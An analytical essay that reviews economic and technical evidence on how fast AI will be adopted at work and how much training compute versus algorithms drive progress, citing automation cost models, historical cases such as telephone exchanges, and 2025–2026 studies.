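In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in 2025, Cotra and Narayanan looked for observations that would distinguish their views. Narayanan argued that AI has to learn about unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, so the data arrives no faster than the work happens. He also argued that few people want a system tested on them while it is still making mistakes. Cotra thought AI companies might avoid most of this by training models on games, code and simulations, if what the models learned there carried over to messier work.

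Narayanan and Cotra agreed that this carry-over was the thing to watch. Narayanan said strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count against the speed limit, as would convincing simulations. He said an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding would be "super convincing" even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because high costs don't last long in AI. A general-purpose assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want it would also be a big shift. If each job instead turned out to need billions of its own examples, Cotra would expect harms to appear first in small forms, with time to respond.

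Cotra also asked about a scenario in which outsiders could see AI systems inside AI companies working at the level of team leads, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said that would be "really strong evidence" and would change many of his views. METR had this kind of inside access for its November 2026 estimate, but the estimate provides little information about whether Anthropic trusts AI with its money.

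Part of their disagreement was about which event to forecast, and both could be right. Cotra accepted that AI would take a long time to replace every job, because the most cautious users in medicine and law would resist it. She was concerned with the first very large effects, which she thought might happen inside AI companies within a few years.

### What it costs to automate one task

A firm may have good reason to leave a feasible task to a person. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how often this happens in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They searched the O\*NET catalogue by hand and found 414 vision tasks in US businesses outside farming, such as inspecting goods for damage. Then they asked people who knew the tasks how accurate a worker has to be to keep the job. Their rule is that a firm will automate a task if a vision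 system can do it and

cost of the system < cost of the people

over five years, the assumed life of the system. The two costs are

system = B + D + T + Σ [(M + K × D′) / 1.05ᵗ + (R + K × T′) / (1.05 × 1.22)ᵗ]

people = Σ W × v × n / 1.05ᵗ

where both sums run over t = 0 to 4. In the first formula:

- B is the engineering work to build the system, and M is a year's maintenance.
- D is the cost of the examples used to fine-tune it, and T is the computing cost of that training.
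- D′ and T′ are the same costs each time the firm retrains the system, which it does K times a year because conditions change.
- R is the computing cost of running the system for a year.

In the second formula, W is a worker's annual pay and benefits, v is the share of the job that the task takes up, and n is the number of workers who do it. Dividing by 1.05ᵗ discounts later costs at 5% a year. The 1.22 allows for computing getting cheaper.

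The researchers give the example of a small bakery where five bakers check ingredients by eye. Checking takes up about 6% of the job, and each baker costs $48,000 a year, so the most that automation could save is

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year

After discounting, that comes to about $65,000 over five years. In the study's main case, B is $1,765,000 and M is $242,840, so engineering alone costs about $2.87 million over the same period. The bakery would need around 220 bakers to break even, a threshold Svanberg and colleagues call the minimum viable scale.

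Across the US economy, vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay. Only 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay, goes to tasks that firms would save money by automating. Most workers are in firms where almost no vision task is worth automating, and even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

The 23% is less precise than it looks because the researchers took engineering costs from a single case study and applied them to every task. The system in that study made predictions from data over time rather than interpreting images. The estimate also depends heavily on how accurate a system must be. By the researchers' formula, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as many examples. About 40% of the tasks needed more than 95% accuracy, and the researchers had no measurements in that range, so they extrapolated. When they varied their cost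 assumptions one at a time, no single change raised the share above 33%. A system worth twice as much as the worker it replaced would raise it to 30%.

Even if a system cost only $1,000, some tasks wouldn't be worth automating, because a lot of work consists of small tasks spread across small firms. Svanberg and colleagues found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of work worth automating to rise linearly. If costs fell by 10% a year, less than half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2042, but if they halved every year, the share would reach half in 2026.

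### How far general-purpose models change the calculation

All of this concerned computer vision, and a firm that wants help with invoices today wouldn't normally start by collecting thousands of labelled photographs. Svanberg and colleagues thought their reasoning would also apply to language models, but noted that skill with language carries over better from one setting to another and that firms already have plenty of text from emails and customer support. They still expected firms to need fine-tuning for specialised knowledge, such as details of their products. They also expected progress in general models to slow as training costs rose, but it has not slowed.

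The study's "bare-bones" case comes closest to describing a firm with a good general model. It assumes that data and computing are free and that the firm pays only for a small engineering team, which costs $165,000 to build the system and $122,840 a year to maintain it. The share of work worth automating then rises from 23% to 49%. So if each firm still has to hire its own engineers, people would keep about half of the work even if the model were free.

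Alternatively, one company can build a system and sell it to everyone. If a single system did each task across the whole country, 88% of vision work by pay would be worth automating. Suppose a supplier spends the full $2.87 million on an invoice system and shares the cost among 1,000 firms, each of which spends another $30,000 over five years on connecting and maintaining it. The second amount is invented. For each accounts clerk, the possible saving is the $20,000 a year that the firm pays for time spent on invoices. The number of workers a firm would need to break even, ignoring data and running costs, is then:

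| Type of system | Cost to the firm over five years | Bakers | Clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for one firm | $2.87 million | 220 | 32 |
| Bare-bones, built for one firm | $723,000 | 56 | 8 |
| Shared by 1,000 firms | $33,000 | 3 | 1 |

Nearly all of the cost in the last row is the firm's own setup and upkeep. General-purpose models therefore remove much of what made vision systems expensive, but it is still unclear how much work it takes to fit a product to each user. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a later article by members of the same team, calls this work "last mile" customisation and expects it to remain costly. That seems too pessimistic for invoices, which are similar everywhere, but more plausible for a job built around one firm's unusual products, unless AI can do the customising too.

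Sellers of a shared system also have to find customers. Svanberg and colleagues expected resistance from managers and workers, and cited a success rate as low as 20% for attempts to sell software to large companies. In their simulation, shared systems would automate a significant amount of vision work within ten years if their scale grew by 20% a year, but would take decades at 5% a year. These growth rates are assumptions, so the simulation doesn't show which is more likely.

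The cost model also leaves out assistance, because it covers only systems that replace a person at a task and match that person's accuracy. A clerk who pastes a confusing invoice into a chatbot needs no engineers, so such use can spread much faster than the table suggests.

### Checking and liability

Any system that makes mistakes needs somebody to check its work, and the checking can use up the savings. If the clerk takes m minutes to process an invoice by hand and c minutes to check one, and the system gets a fraction e wrong, the time per invoice is

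c + e × m

Suppose a clerk takes 10 minutes to process an invoice by hand, and has to redo the 5% that the system gets wrong. If checking each invoice takes 2 minutes, the clerk spends an average of 2.5 minutes per invoice and saves 75% of the time. But if the clerk has to open the purchase order and delivery note again, a check might take 7 minutes, and the saving falls to 25%. A more accurate system barely helps until it is good enough for the firm to stop checking every invoice. This is one way a model can improve a lot on tests without much effect on the people using it.

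Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* gives an example from medicine. AI has long been able to transcribe conversations, but transcription tools for doctors sometimes invented things that nobody had said. Medical and technical experts usually have to solve this kind of problem together, which takes time. Narayanan said in the conversation with Cotra that AI tools that write research reports were already more useful than shopping agents, because a reader can ignore a bad paragraph but a bad purchase costs money.

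Liability determines who pays for such mistakes. Suppose the system makes 5,000 payments a year and saves the building supplies firm $4 on each, or $20,000 in total. The saving is gone if one payment in 10,000, or one every two years, sends $40,000 to a fraudster whom the clerk would have caught. The supplier of the system could accept the liability, but it would charge for doing so. The firm could also have a person approve every change of bank details, which would keep most of the saving, but the clerk's job would still exist.

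The penalties are larger in medicine. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as reasons doctors don't simply hand decisions to a chatbot. Narayanan's slides also include a 2016 prediction by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should therefore stop training them. Projections still show employment in radiology growing for decades. Narayanan says nobody has identified an ability that explains this, and suspects that a job may be more than its tasks. Legal responsibility could be part of the explanation.

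Still, hospitals don't always wait for proof that a tool works. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes a tool from the health software company Epic that warns doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 170 hospitals and other providers had introduced it since 2017, and then a study found that it performed poorly. The tool hadn't needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration. Organisations can adopt a product before they know whether it works if it comes from an existing supplier and doesn't require a regulator's review.

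### Regulation, private data and training

The economist Michael Webb expects regulation to slow AI most in the professions where it could do the most. He told 80,000 Hours that the jobs most exposed to AI are around the 88th percentile of pay and include law and accountancy. Lawyers, accountants and doctors are good at protecting themselves through organisations that set professional standards and influence who may practise. Webb expects these organisations to argue for keeping a person involved in every decision. Rapid progress wouldn't necessarily overwhelm them, since "you can always pass a bill to say no". The argument applies more to auditors, who sign off a firm's accounts, than to accounts clerks, who need no licence.

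Such rules can hold back a whole industry even when everyone can see the drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology.

Private data causes a less visible delay. Svanberg and colleagues studied a manufacturer that wanted customers to send in photos of broken parts so that a vision system could identify the replacements. No outside developer was likely to have pictures of all that firm's parts. The firms that would buy a shared product often hold the data needed to make it work well, and they may not want to give that data to a supplier that also serves their competitors. A general model avoids some of this delay if it can read a firm's catalogue when needed, without fine-tuning, but the firm still has to have a catalogue and someone has to give the model permission to use it.

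People then have to learn to work with the system. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, suggests that hospitals add categories for AI to their incident reports and teach risk managers how AI can cause harm or obscure the source of harm. It also suggests comparing the system's performance with what the vendor reported. These steps take time from people who are already busy, even though none of them is difficult.

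Retraining is harder for workers who lose their jobs, which gives them a reason to resist automation. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that when American cities automated their telephone exchanges, younger women took other kinds of work, but existing operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

An employer can avoid redundancies by not replacing people who leave. Webb points out that at a company with very high turnover, this could remove a whole category of staff within about a year. In an accounts department where a fifth of the clerks leave each year, halving the number would take about three years. Relying on turnover therefore delays the fall in clerk numbers after a firm adopts AI, but by far less than decades.

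### Electric motors in factories

The argument that adoption takes decades relies mostly on the last stage, in which firms reorganise. The standard example is the electric dynamo. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David argued that its history could explain why computers had raised productivity so little.

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and London and New York had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But in 1900 there was little sign that electricity had made business more efficient. Factories were built around a single large steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. They had several floors to keep the machines close to the engine, and machines were arranged more by the power they needed than by the order of the work.

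Many factory owners first used electricity only to replace the steam engine, which saved some fuel but left the layout unchanged. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order the product moved through them. This rearrangement often required a new building.

janbeger, in *The Installation Trap*, a blog post on this history, gives figures for the United States. Electric motors supplied 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The growth of total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it, barely changed in the first twenty years. In the decade after 1919 it reached 5.3% a year.

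The equivalent for the building supplies firm would be to have an AI agent type invoices into the same forms and send them through the same approvals. With a redesigned process, the firm might check each delivery as it arrives and pay for it that day instead of in a monthly payment run. To do so, it would have to renegotiate terms with suppliers, satisfy its auditor, and get the warehouse to record deliveries properly.

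Webb dates the arrival of electrification to 1894 and of information technology to 1971, and says that each took about 30 years to reach 50% adoption. Computers and software were still only about 2% of the American capital stock in 1990, and 8% by 2000. The two adoption times are strikingly similar, but two cases are weak evidence of a general pattern. Electrification needed power stations, wiring and new factories, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI runs on. AI adoption should therefore take less than 30 years, although reorganising may take as long as it did before.

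### Ninety years of telephone exchanges

Automating telephone exchanges was closer to automating office work, because a machine replaced people at a single, narrow task. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, took so long to do it. Operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard. In the 1920s they made up over half the workforce of AT&T, which was then the largest employer in the United States. An inventor came up with a mechanical switch in March 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced the last local operators on 4 June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California.

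AT&T was testing automatic switches in the 1900s. It had plenty of money and capable managers, and it made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the early delay arose because prices, billing, equipment and customer relations had all developed around manual switching, so AT&T had to change them along with the switchboard. It also had to adapt the technology to its business. They conclude that a task is harder to automate the more it interacts with other tasks, even if the task itself is simple.

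That doesn't explain the next 59 years, which had more to do with size. An exchange with n lines has

n × (n − 1) / 2

possible connections. With 50 lines that is 1,225, which an operator can manage. With 10,000 lines it is about 50 million. Manual switching therefore became much harder in big cities, and this was the problem AT&T wanted to solve. In a village the machine had little to offer. Webb adds that replacing an exchange had a large fixed cost, which made little sense where it would save the wages of one operator. So AT&T started with the cities and reached the small exchanges as the equipment improved and towns grew.

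Ninety years overstates the adoption lag. The switch of 1889 was an early invention, and it isn't clear that it could have handled a large city's calls to the required standard. A better starting point might be between AT&T's tests in the 1900s and 1919, which still leaves about 60 to 75 years until the last exchange. Most callers had dial service long before that. Counting to the last exchange measures how long it takes for every job to go, which even Cotra expects to be a long time.

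The second delay is probably a poor guide to AI, because a supplier of AI software doesn't have to send an engineer to each village with a new machine. The first is more relevant, because the clerk's invoices affect the warehouse, the suppliers, the bank and the auditor, much as the switchboard affected the rest of AT&T. AT&T also had no competitor to take its customers while it reorganised. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that its regulated monopoly explains the delay, because regulation rewarded capital spending and a large company can spread its costs. But a firm with rivals still has one more reason to adopt quickly than AT&T had.

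Feigenbaum and Gross also mention technologies that spread quickly. Farmers adopted hybrid seed corn fast where it suited local conditions, because they could farm much as before. Antibiotics and vaccines spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without major changes to medical practice. Important technologies therefore don't always take decades to spread. These examples suggest that an AI product that fits into an existing step, such as detecting suspicious payments, could spread in a few years, while one that requires a new way of running the firm will take longer.

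### The productivity J-curve

If adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise, the costs of reorganising should show up before the benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues called this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021. When a firm adopts a major new technology, it spends a lot on things that don't appear on its balance sheet, such as new procedures and staff training. Official statistics count the hours people spend on this work but mostly leave out what it produces. Measured productivity therefore stalls or falls at first, then rises when the investment pays off.

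Suppose a firm has 100 employees and produces $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its processes, and output falls to $9 million. Measured output per employee falls by 10%, even though the ten are doing valuable work. Two years later they return to their old jobs, and the new processes let the firm produce $12 million. Output per employee is now 20% higher than at the start. Measured productivity is too low during the redesign and too high afterwards, because the work that produced the gain was never counted.

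The J-curve fits the history of electric motors well, but it makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. In the first two years, a firm whose redesign will fail looks the same as one whose redesign will succeed. Slow productivity growth in the early years of AI is therefore compatible with both a later surge and a technology that doesn't help much. Better evidence would be how much firms are spending on reorganisation and whether those that started earliest are now pulling ahead.

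### An early forecast from McKinsey

When Svanberg and colleagues wrote, the only forecast they knew of for the pace of AI adoption came from a 2023 report by the consulting firm McKinsey. It estimated adoption at between 4% and 55%, and they complained that it was unclear what to conclude from such a range.

A rough calculation translates it into years. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the logarithm of p / (1 − p) rises steadily, where p is the share of adoption. If a technology starts at 1% and takes 30 years to reach 50%, roughly as Webb describes for electricity and computers, the time from 4% to 55% is

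30 × [ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.04/0.96)] / [ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.01/0.99)] ≈ 22 years

The gap between McKinsey's low and high estimates was therefore equal to about two decades of ordinary technological change. Adoption near 4% would match what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while adoption near 55% would be hard to reconcile with their view. Almost any figure in between would be consistent with McKinsey's estimates.

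## How much performance at work rises with training compute

An adoption lag starts when a model becomes able to do the work, so it matters how much closer each increase in training compute brings models to that point. Researchers can't work this out from scaling laws for text, so they have tried to measure it more directly. They have timed professionals using different models, asked experienced workers to grade what models produce, and related the length of task a model can finish to its developer's research budget.

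### Professionals working with 13 different models

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific, after screening out about 90% of applicants. Each participant did one task from their own profession, such as analysing an A/B test or evaluating a vendor's contract, and took 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

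People with AI got better grades and earned more per minute. The plain averages for basic earnings per minute are $0.98 without AI and $1.47 with it, a rise of 50%. Merali reports a rise of 81%, calculated against a baseline taken from a regression with controls. Average time per task fell by only about two minutes out of 27, which could be due to chance. Average earnings per minute could still rise this much because a few people who finish very quickly have a large effect on that average.

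Merali then asked whether better models saved more time. Each year of model progress, measured by release date, came with about 8% less time per task, and each tenfold increase in training compute came with 6.3% less. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so compute alone would account for

log₁₀(6.2) × 0.0608 = 0.048

of a yearly total of 0.083, where 0.0608 is the fitted effect of a tenfold increase on the logarithm of time taken. Merali attributes the rest to better algorithms and reports a split of 56% to 44% in the results, and 58% to 42% in the discussion. The arithmetic above gives the second.

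The yearly trend is reasonably solid, but the compute effect is much less certain. If compute made no difference, chance would still produce an effect at least this large about 31% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% less time per tenfold increase in compute to 6% more, so compute could account for anything from none to all of the gain. Even this interval may be too narrow, because compute varies only between models, and the 316 AI users in the calculation used only 13. The yearly trend also includes the people without AI, whom Merali counted as having a model from November 2022, while the compute effect leaves them out. Subtracting the compute effect from the yearly trend therefore doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of algorithms.

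A 6.3% time saving for each tenfold increase in training compute looks small. If the accounts clerk needs 25 minutes for a task with today's model, a model trained with a hundred times as much compute would cut that to 22 minutes, and one trained with ten thousand times as much would save less than a quarter of the time. But these times are for assisted work, in which a person still has to read the task, question the model and write something up, however good the model is.

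The gains were smaller on tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI added $0.34 a minute to total earnings on these tasks, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. Time savings also grew more slowly, at 4.8% per year of model progress compared with 10.7%. When Merali controls for participants' backgrounds, both figures are about 10%, though the estimate for the multi-step tasks remains too imprecise to rule out no improvement. Participants had only a chat window with limited access to tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents.

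Merali used these results to project a 20% rise in US productivity over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9%), the average gain on those tasks (175%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The 175% gain builds on the 81% figure. Starting from 50% instead lowers the projected productivity rise to about 14%.

### Better answers that people made worse

Merali also had 11 of the models do the analysis and writing tasks alone. Their grades rose by a statistically significant 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The best models averaged above 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5.

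People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models, whose own answers scored between 3.3 and 3.7, but made the strongest models' drafts worse. The estimated effect of compute on their grades was close to zero. Its 95% range is wide but excludes the 0.51-point gain for models working alone.

Merali suggests that people can't improve work that is much better than their own, and that they may stop once the result seems good enough. The second explanation doesn't fit the incentives well, because an average of 4.3 is below the grade that earned the bonus. Anyone who submitted a top model's answer unchanged would probably have doubled their pay. Perhaps participants couldn't tell how good the answer was, or gave the model an incomplete description of the task.

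Trials in which workers use a model can underestimate how feasible it is for the model to do the work alone, at least on short tasks where all the information is in the instructions. If an accounts department gives its clerks a stronger model and their letters to suppliers don't improve, the model might still write better letters on its own than the clerks do.

### Task length, model size and model age

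Mertens and colleagues, whose 60,000 worker ratings came up earlier, tested 41 models working alone on a much wider range of tasks. The models were released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers rated each answer from 1 to 9 by how they thought a manager would see it, and a 7 meant it was usable without edits. In the July 2026 version of the study, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% met the standard of an average worker, and 27% exceeded it.

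The researchers fitted this relationship between p, the chance that an answer is usable without edits, and T, the number of minutes the task takes a person:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

The left side is the log-odds of success. At a 60% success rate, it equals ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. A task ten times as long has log-odds 0.27 lower, or 0.135, so its success rate is 53.4%, about 6.6 percentage points lower.

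That is a surprisingly gentle decline. METR's time-horizon study, which used mostly software and research tasks, had a slope of −1.08, four times as steep:

| Length of task | Success with slope −0.27 | Success with slope −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times as long | 53% | 34% |
| 100 times as long | 47% | 15% |

When success falls steeply with task length, an improving model quickly goes from nearly always failing at long tasks to nearly always succeeding, which Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave". If the decline is gentle, success rises across tasks of all lengths at once, like a tide. The decline is even gentler for office and administrative support, which includes accounts clerks. Models succeeded at 64% of those tasks, and their success rate fell by only about 3 percentage points when tasks were ten times longer.

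The slope is probably this gentle partly because of how the study was designed. Each task had to fit all the necessary information into about 150 words, and the researchers told models to answer in at most 700 words. A report that takes a person two days, mostly for research, might then be a page of writing for the model. Workers also estimated how long tasks take, and errors in those estimates flatten the slope. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's result, which seems too large an error. They think the main reason for the difference is the kind of work, since software tasks often depend on a chain of steps that all have to be right.

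The study also separates model size from model age. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks, and their lead shrank as tasks got longer. Models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length. Both patterns held when the researchers accounted for size and age together. This suggests that long tasks may need extra training, such as reinforcement learning, in how to combine steps. If so, a larger model without that training would help the clerk more with single emails than with the month-end accounts. This is indirect evidence about compute, because size is only part of training compute and newer models often used more compute as well as better methods.

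The leading models' log-odds of success rose by about 0.36 per year. Starting from a 60% success rate in mid-2024 on tasks of about an hour and a half, six more years at that pace would bring the log-odds to 0.405 + 6 × 0.36 = 2.57, a success rate of 93%. Mertens and colleagues project 88% to 97% for 2030, depending on task length, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average person's. They also calculate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, but they prefer not to rely on this number. When success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a slight improvement in success corresponds to a huge increase in length. The length of task that models could do at an 80% success rate never exceeded about five minutes in the period they studied.

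They call the 2030 figures an upper bound because limits on money, chips and new ideas could slow progress. That now looks too cautious, since Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason step by step. The newest model in the survey also dates from August 2025. The projection still covers only self-contained text tasks, not whole jobs.

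### Time horizons and research budgets

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that METR's time horizon and AI developers' compute both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025. They argue that one caused the other, partly through training and partly through research. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

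Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier that turns training compute into effective compute. The second equation describes how experiments produce better algorithms. E is the compute used for those experiments, the constant β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help.

After some time, algorithms settle into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Suppose training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute, so that both grow at the same rate g. Suppose also that F is a power law with exponent γ, which is the only form that lets both observed trends stay exponential. Then

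growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

These are logarithmic growth rates, so halving g turns fourfold yearly growth into twofold. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with unchanged algorithms would multiply the time horizon by 10^0.45, or 2.8. They take λ/β to be about 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI, which raises the exponent to about 0.89 when better algorithms are included. If research compute quadruples each year, the horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.89, or 3.4, each year and doubles about every seven months, which matches the doubling time METR measured. If research compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes about 14 months to double.

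To test part of this, the researchers compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms and differ mainly in compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between parameters and data. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off a little for the largest models. The test also can't show that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the more doubtful half of the argument.

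They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability it delays that horizon by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

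The delays depend on the assumption that research is limited by compute, not by the number of people or AI systems available to do it. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, which changes the result little. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. But the result could fail if AI greatly expanded the effective research workforce. If that workforce grew tenfold a year, the same model implies that the time horizon would eventually nearly double each year with no additional compute. OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year.

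### How fast the compute requirement falls

Any estimate of what compute contributes also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, which gives every model an ability score and every benchmark a difficulty. The method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related ability to training compute, F:

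ability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, since models of the same generation share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

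Leading models gained 0.55 units of ability a year in total, so by these figures better algorithms and data produced a little over half of the progress. That share is higher than Merali's 42% to 44% but lower than the guess in *My picture of the present in AI* that algorithms account for around 60% or 80%.

The factor of six is very uncertain. It depends on k, which varied a lot between the three generations: Llama 2 implies a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Other estimates fall within it:

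| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from a halving time of 8 months | 2.8-fold | none given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 | 4-fold | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the first and third of these, along with another estimate of about threefold, and notes that they agree closely. Agreement between independent sources is reassuring, but Amodei's figure is a guess, and most of the measured estimates have ranges so wide that they could easily agree.

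*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives a much higher estimate. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates how quickly the smallest amount of compute that reached each level of ability fell. The rate is between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. At 60-fold, the compute requirement halves every two months. The post's forecast for the following year was more modest, at about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

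This measures catch-up, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reproduce an ability that somebody has already reached. Advancing the frontier may be harder, since a follower knows that the goal is possible and can sometimes learn from the leader's model. Commenters also objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training, either of which makes them look more efficient than they are. Another objection was that reasoning models partly replace training compute by using more compute each time they answer. The author replied that a better training method is what algorithmic progress means. That is fair as long as the compute used to run the model is counted elsewhere.

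The difference greatly affects how long a shortage of compute would hold AI back. If training compute stopped growing, a hundredfold gain in effective compute would take 3.7 years with algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, and about 1.5 years with algorithms improving 20-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress might come from better data. If so, this progress could be harder to carry over to ordinary jobs, because data that improves a model's mathematics won't necessarily teach it to settle a billing dispute.

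### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

A deeper problem with splitting gains between compute and algorithms is that some algorithms help only when there is plenty of compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard design in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who compares the two designs at the larger scale would credit algorithms with a fourfold gain, but the same invention would have improved efficiency by only 10% if compute had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP.

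According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that a handful of scale-dependent methods account for the vast majority of past progress in pre-training. On this view, progress came largely from a few old ideas that became more useful as compute increased, rather than from a steady flow of new ones. A halt in compute growth would then also stop much of the algorithmic progress, and the estimates in the table would be poor guides to what happens next.

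Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for AI improving itself rapidly on a fixed amount of compute, but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, against recent methods and at close to their current scale. Compute doesn't grow enough in a few months for the gains from older methods to inflate the result much. Davidson is guessing about what companies do in private, and asks them to publish the data that would test the guess.

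### Leading models trained with less than expected

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. He added that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent gains in ability.

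Epoch AI assumed in its 2023 forecast that a leading training run used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that year. If such runs had quadrupled in size each year since, they would have reached 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, at least 15 times as much as most Claude models used. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the shortfall in compute must have mattered less than the trend implied.

*backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post by backslashN (2026), quotes the statement and adds that someone else at Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more. A model's training compute also doesn't normally include experiments or the training of a larger model that it learned from. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So the evidence weakens forecasts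 based on the size of a single training run more than it weakens Whitfill and colleagues' formula, which uses a developer's total research compute.

Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had just published the pre-training loss (the error in predicting text) of the company's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

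A sudden break like this could come from much larger training runs, better methods or both, and the loss figures alone don't show which. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the figures are also better evidence about programming than about office work. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. A text scaling law applied to o3's pre-training would have predicted an ability close to GPT-4o's.

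### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks with access to internal data. The findings bear directly on whether compute explains recent progress, and they led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier.

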